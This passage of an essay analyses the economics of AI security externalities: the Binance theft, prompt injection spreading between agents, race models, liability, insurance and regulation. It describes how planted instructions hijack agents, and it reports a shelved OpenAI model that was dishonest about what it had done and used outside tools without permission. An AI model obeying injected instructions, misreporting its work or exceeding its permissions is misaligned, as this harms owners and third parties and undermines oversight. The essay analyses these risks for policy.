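Prompt reporting is a separate precaution that takes very little effort. The main downside for the company is probably embarrassment, while almost all the benefit goes to the damaged system's owner. A company that cares only about its own losses therefore has a reason to stay quiet, though the published documents don't establish why OpenAI took so long. The Australian review recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare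 Breach* (2026). The government has also announced plans for a regulator that could fine AI developers.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. In September another engineer went through several rounds of fake job interviews and downloaded a coding test containing malware. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they used stolen login details to empty the company's wallets.

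The attackers used Binance's AI tool in only one step of a long attack. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that none of the other steps needed AI. In his view, the new element was the use of the victim's own AI. The published account doesn't show whether the attackers would have failed without it.

Most of the direct loss fell on Binance, which had chosen to use the tool, so it isn't external harm. The company promised to cover all customer losses and had repaid its users by 3 December (Brooks, 2026, *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*). About $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted by early November, leaving around $3.45 billion missing.

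Binance's own potential losses were enough to justify expensive precautions, even without counting harm to outsiders. Lowering the yearly chance of losing $3.45 billion by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth about $345,000 a year to the company. If it neglected a cheap precaution that would have worked, it more likely misjudged the danger than chose to let outsiders bear the cost.

Customers still have less protection against the next theft, because Binance used about half of its emergency fund, according to Stone (2026) in *Binance SAFU Fund Is Half Spent After the Hack*. Even the whole fund would have covered less than a fifth of the $6.3 billion. Customers got their money back because the company had plenty of other money. Customers of a poorer exchange might have borne the loss themselves.

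The theft may also harm people who have never used Binance. Analysts quoted in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) think the money could help pay for North Korea's military. Lee puts the theft at 22% of the country's economic output in 2025. After subtracting the frozen and intercepted money, the thieves kept at most about 12% of output. Repaying customers would not help anyone the money is used against.

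Segal also pointed out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has infected a work computer has a personal reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance. A similar conflict of interest can affect the supervision of agents. An employee who clicks "approve" without checking saves their own time while the employer bears any loss, so a precaution can be worthwhile for the company but not for the employee.

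### How harm passes between agents

An agent often reads material written by strangers, such as web pages, emails and shared files. In an attack called prompt injection, a criminal plants instructions in this material, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its owner's. If it works, the criminal can act with whatever permissions the owner has given the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, warns that AI systems open new routes for attack when they have excessive access, rely on untrusted material or act automatically without adequate safeguards.

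Harm can then spread because agents increasingly read what other agents write. A hijacked agent might send messages or edit documents that a customer's agent later trusts. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this in a laboratory with a message that AI email assistants copied into the emails they sent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists such network effects among the main sources of risk when many agents interact.

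A harmful instruction passed from one company's AI agent to another's is like a transferred bag in Kunreuther and Heal's airline example. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has a 5% chance each year of being hijacked through a web page, which would cost the company $100,000. The agent also deals with ten suppliers' agents, each with a 1% chance of passing on a harmful instruction. Protecting the agent against bad web pages would be worth $5,000 a year if the suppliers were all safe, but it is worth about $4,500 if they are careless, because one of their agents might cause the loss anyway.

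The suppliers' carelessness therefore hardly changes the company's incentive. The harm that the company's agent can do to the suppliers is a bigger problem. If a hijacked agent has a 20% chance of costing each supplier $100,000, the suppliers' combined expected loss is $200,000, twice the company's own. Protection that costs $8,000 a year is then worth less than its price to the company, although it is worth about $14,500 to the company and its suppliers together.

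Even that leaves out further spread. In this example, each hijacked agent hijacks two others on average, so the outbreak could keep growing. If every agent had a check that stopped 89% of these attempts, the average would fall to 0.22 and the outbreak would die out. But if each agent dealt with 100 others instead of ten, the average would be 2.2 even with the check. Many agents also run on the same few AI models, so an instruction that hijacks one agent is more likely to work on the others.

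The success rate of such attacks varies a lot between products. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test agents on 72 planted-instruction scenarios, ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. Against an OpenAI model, 19% succeeded with full access and no automatic review, and about 6% with OpenAI's automatic review. OpenAI has since updated its review system, so the ranking may have changed.

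For the company in the example, a supplier's choice of agent could matter as much as the company's own choice. The company can't easily inspect the supplier's agent, but it can limit what its own agent does based only on what another agent tells it. For instance, it could require a person to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details. Such changes are rare, so confirming them would take only a few minutes a year.

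## AI developers and harms larger than they could pay for

A company that uses AI agents can limit what they do, but it usually can't check how carefully the developer trained and tested the model behind them. In the cases that worry specialists most, a careless developer might lose control of an AI system or help somebody make a biological weapon. Most of the victims would be people who had never used the product.

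A developer can rationally spend too little on safety, from everyone else's point of view, if four premises hold:

1. **Safety costs money and time.** Staff and computing power that test a model can't also improve it or serve customers.
2. **Part of the harm from a failure falls on outsiders.** This is the same external harm that an infected router causes, on a larger scale.
3. **Rivals gain if one firm slows down.** Nobody loses customers to a neighbour by patching a router, but a developer that delays a model may.
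4. **A firm can't lose more than it owns.** Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the firm, a bigger one costs the firm nothing extra.

### What a bankrupt firm can't pay

Someone is judgment-proof if they couldn't pay for the full harm they might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company can lose only $100 million, however much a court awards. It therefore has too little reason to run the plant safely, and may build a plant that shouldn't be built.

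Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion, while the expected loss to society is $10 billion. Spending $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk would leave society $8 billion better off, but the developer would refuse because the precaution would save it only $0.5 billion.

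The same precaution is worth its cost to society whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.02%, but it is worth its cost to the developer only above 0.4%. Being judgment-proof therefore explains why a developer would neglect small chances of enormous harm, but not why it would ignore a 5% chance of disaster, since avoiding that would be worth $25 billion to its shareholders.

Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it. Suppose each extra $1 billion spent on safety cuts the remaining risk by about 63%. Society does best if the developer spends $2.3 billion, which lowers the risk to 0.01%. But the developer spends nothing, because even the first dollar reduces its own expected losses by only 50 cents. It would have to be worth more than $1 trillion for any of this spending to pay off.

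Shavell finds that a negligence rule works better than strict liability here, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing. If due care means spending $2.3 billion, a firm worth $3.7 trillion would be barely willing to spend that much under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the same firm would spend only $1.3 billion. A developer worth $500 billion would spend nothing under either rule. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability can produce more care when care costs money. In this example, paying for care out of the firm's assets barely changes the figures, because disaster is very unlikely.

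A developer's market value also overstates what victims could collect. Much of it reflects profits that investors hope for, and a disaster might eliminate those. The shareholders would still lose $500 billion, so the incentive to prevent a disaster is the same, but the victims might receive a small fraction of that amount.

### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

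A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* · *e* more than losing. But the team already has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

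*s* = *μ* / (*e* · *n*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With five teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, safety is 0.4 and disaster follows 60% of the time. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, all with *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
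| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always helps, and having fewer teams usually does too. Knowledge makes things worse because a team has more reason to cut corners if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

The model includes no outsiders, so rivalry alone can produce neglect. Someone who skips protection in the two-party security game saves only its price, while a team that skips precautions in the race also improves its chance of winning the prize. Since only the winner's safety matters, a losing team's precautions protect nobody.

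The percentages depend heavily on how bad the teams think a disaster would be. At full enmity, a team considers losing the race as bad as a catastrophe. That might be true of a firm that would go bankrupt either way, but it hardly describes the firm's employees, who would presumably much rather lose their jobs than die. If teams considered a disaster much worse than losing, they would take more care.

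### Newer models of the race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and this is the only loss the firms count.

When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, only restraint is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, as in the security game when protection costs between 180 and 200, so firms might hold back if they trust each other but would race if they don't.

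A risk that firms consider low may alarm everyone else. Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race ahead of safety and 10% if both keep pace with it, and that the danger is constant once they are ahead. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both firms do better racing forever than keeping pace forever unless the chance of disaster exceeds about 10% a year. They accept this risk because they ignore the losses of everyone outside the two firms, not because either is trying to beat the other.

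In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing about rivals' progress can increase the danger. In their model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so knowing a rival's position can affect only how much safety the team gives up. Real developers release models every few months and can respond to each other, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's result.

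Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the speed comes from rivalry. Three labs are developing AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a 1 − e^(−*H*) chance of catastrophe, so a 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. A lab agrees to one more month of delay only if that cuts the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. This figure has three parts:

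- 0.0025 because later profits are worth less
- 0.005 because the lab ignores what a disaster would cost the other two
- 0.075 because delay lowers its chance of becoming the market leader

A rule that bound all three labs and served only their joint profits would require a cut of 0.0025. The labs would then take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. They would put only 0.06% of computing power into making models more capable, which is close to a halt.

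When one lab slows down, a rival collects the prize, so it isn't lost to society. If rivalry is as strong as Gan assumes, a lab that arrives three months after two evenly matched rivals has a 29% chance of winning instead of 33%. In a market worth $1 trillion, that delay costs the lab nearly $50 billion on average. A developer worth $500 billion would accept the delay voluntarily only if it lowered the chance of ruin by almost ten percentage points.

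One lab's restraint therefore achieves fairly little. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. One lab's restraint does not cause the kind of tipping that led the other airlines to start screening bags once the riskiest one did.

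These figures are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of rivalry so that labs would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of rivalry produces that speed. Gan reports that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though the researchers weren't asked about a full-speed race. When Gan starts from 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but labs' disregard for each other's losses matters slightly more than the prize.

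Critics also question the basic assumptions of race models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models assume the winner takes everything, although several AI products might well coexist. It adds that many of the worst risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users, which would give developers more reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its own race model has only two players, who are identical and cannot choose how much to spend on safety research.

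*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This suggests that the most dangerous firm may be one that is losing the race. But it is only weak evidence about AI developers, because a company has lawyers, a board and months to decide.

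### Charging developers for disasters they haven't caused

A court couldn't collect $10 trillion from an AI developer after a catastrophe, and the courts themselves might not survive one. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore proposes that when a developer causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took.

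In the example, $9.5 billion of society's expected loss comes from harm the developer could not pay for. Suppose the same carelessness has a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion accident first. Punitive damages of $190 billion for that accident would make the developer face the whole expected loss, and it could pay that much. If the chance of the smaller accident is only 1%, the damages would have to be $950 billion, which is more than the firm is worth. Weil's remedy therefore works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes.

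This use of punitive damages also requires courts to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A developer might spend its money on preventing the small accidents without reducing the large risk. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. Here they would be 190 times that compensation. Legislation could relax the conduct requirement, but the limit on the ratio is constitutional.

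### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for the full $10 trillion would be $10 billion, and $9.5 billion of that would cover losses the developer would never have to pay. But if the law required the developer to buy full cover, and the insurer lowered the premium for firms that took the $2 billion precaution, the developer would take the precaution.

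That depends on the insurer being able to see whether the developer is careful. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive for care when insurers can't observe it. A fully insured firm that pays the same premium whatever it does has no financial reason to be careful. Insurers can check whether a building has sprinklers, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AI system would behave well in every situation.

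No insurer could cover $10 trillion. The developer would need $1.5 trillion of cover on top of its own $500 billion just to make the $2 billion precaution worthwhile. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, hold less than $1 trillion in capital between them.

The nuclear industry faced a similar problem. America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as since amended, requires each nuclear site to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident at any plant costs more, the owners of all reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Congress decides what happens above that. Because each company pays for the others' accidents, it has a reason to care how they run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its members.

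An AI version of the Price-Anderson Act would help, but not enough in this example. If five rivals each owed $100 billion after a disaster, they would together gain $0.5 billion from removing the risk, which is half the cost of the precaution. The developer that might cause the disaster would gain the same amount. The Act also caps what the industry owes, so by design it leaves the largest losses with the public.

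A minimum-assets rule could restrict AI development to firms worth at least $2 trillion, the only ones that would take the precaution voluntarily, but this would exclude nearly everyone, including careful firms. Shavell also considers making parent companies or investors liable, which works if they have their own money at stake and some control over the developer.

### Regulation and the law in December 2026

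A regulator can require the $2 billion precaution, whatever the developer could afford to pay after a disaster. Shavell sees two limits to this. The regulator has to know which precautions work, and a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the risk that remains, so it may take on dangerous projects that aren't worth the risk. Shavell adds that the fear of prison can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by damages.

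| Measure | What it asks of developers | Most it can cost them | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
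| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, as revised | Compensate people harmed by defective software, without proof of fault | Compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data | Covers products sold from 9 December 2026 |

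The European fine could be large enough to offset a developer's incentive to skip the precaution. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, exactly the difference between what the precaution costs and what it saves the firm. But the fine offsets the incentive only if the regulator is certain to catch the violation. California's fine is far too small to close the gap, although a firm that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it might be embarrassed.

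Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord doesn't address how fast the firms develop AI. Gan models audits that lead every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

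The White House is considering making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the framework in July as not yet enacted. If Congress passed it without adding federal duties, American developers might face fewer requirements than they do now.

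### How developers differ from home users

Herley's users are numerous, busy and badly informed, and nobody can find out which of them was careless. By contrast, only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and victims and regulators can identify them. These companies employ specialists who study the dangers, so the effort of learning about a risk is a poor excuse for ignoring it. A lawsuit that would be hopeless against 300,000 router owners is feasible against one developer, at least for harm it can pay for.

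Customers may also make safety profitable. In the example, the developer would take the $2 billion precaution if a reputation for safety brought in $1.5 billion in extra profit. But customers can reward only what they notice, and nobody can tell from using a chatbot whether it carries a 0.1% chance of disaster or none.

OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. It had planned to launch the model in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, CNA reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

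*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It was more often dishonest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

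The decision counts against the idea that a developer will always release whatever it has. It is weaker evidence about external harm, because paying customers would suffer from both faults, and an agent that lies about its work is a bad product. The decision may also be only a delay, since Zeff reports that OpenAI will work on the safety of future models and expects them to be even more capable. A harder test would be whether a developer would withhold a model that customers loved and that endangered only people who don't use it.

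In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh list three other heads of AI companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, among its supporters. These executives might be sincere and still not slow down alone, since each would prefer a common rule to a race but would lose ground by slowing first. Critics suspect self-interest, because government limits could protect established firms from new competitors.

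A developer can't learn from average losses the way a home user can. If six developers each ran a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year, there would be a 94% chance of ten years without one. If each ran a 5% risk, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance, so they could learn little from a clean record about whether they were being careful enough. Nobody would be left to correct the mistake after a catastrophe that killed everyone, whereas a household that guesses wrong about phishing can recover and behave differently next time.

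### Inflated estimates and the cost of delay

Herley complained that security specialists dwell on the worst case without knowing how often it happens, and this complaint applies even more to AI catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that there is no record of similar events from which to calculate the odds. If the true chance in the example were 0.01%, society's expected loss would be $1 billion, so the $2 billion precaution would be a waste.

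Uncertainty doesn't favour neglect, though, because nobody can show that the chance is below 0.02% either. The developer's private calculation is a poor guide to the actual chance, since the firm would refuse the precaution at any figure up to 0.4%.

Delay can harm third parties too. Suppose advanced AI would bring the world $1 trillion a year in benefits. Postponing it for three months would cost $250 billion, so the delay would have to lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by at least 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. By that measure, many proposals to slow down would cost society more than they saved.

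The answer changes if the disaster is human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a three-month delay would mean 1.5 million more deaths. But a 0.02% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths, so removing even that small a risk would justify the delay. People who expect AI's worst failures to be expensive accidents and people who expect them to cause extinction can therefore agree on the probabilities and still disagree about whether to wait.

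Both calculations assume that every developer pauses. If one developer pauses for three months while its rivals carry on, the pause barely delays new medicines for patients, but it also makes the world only slightly safer.
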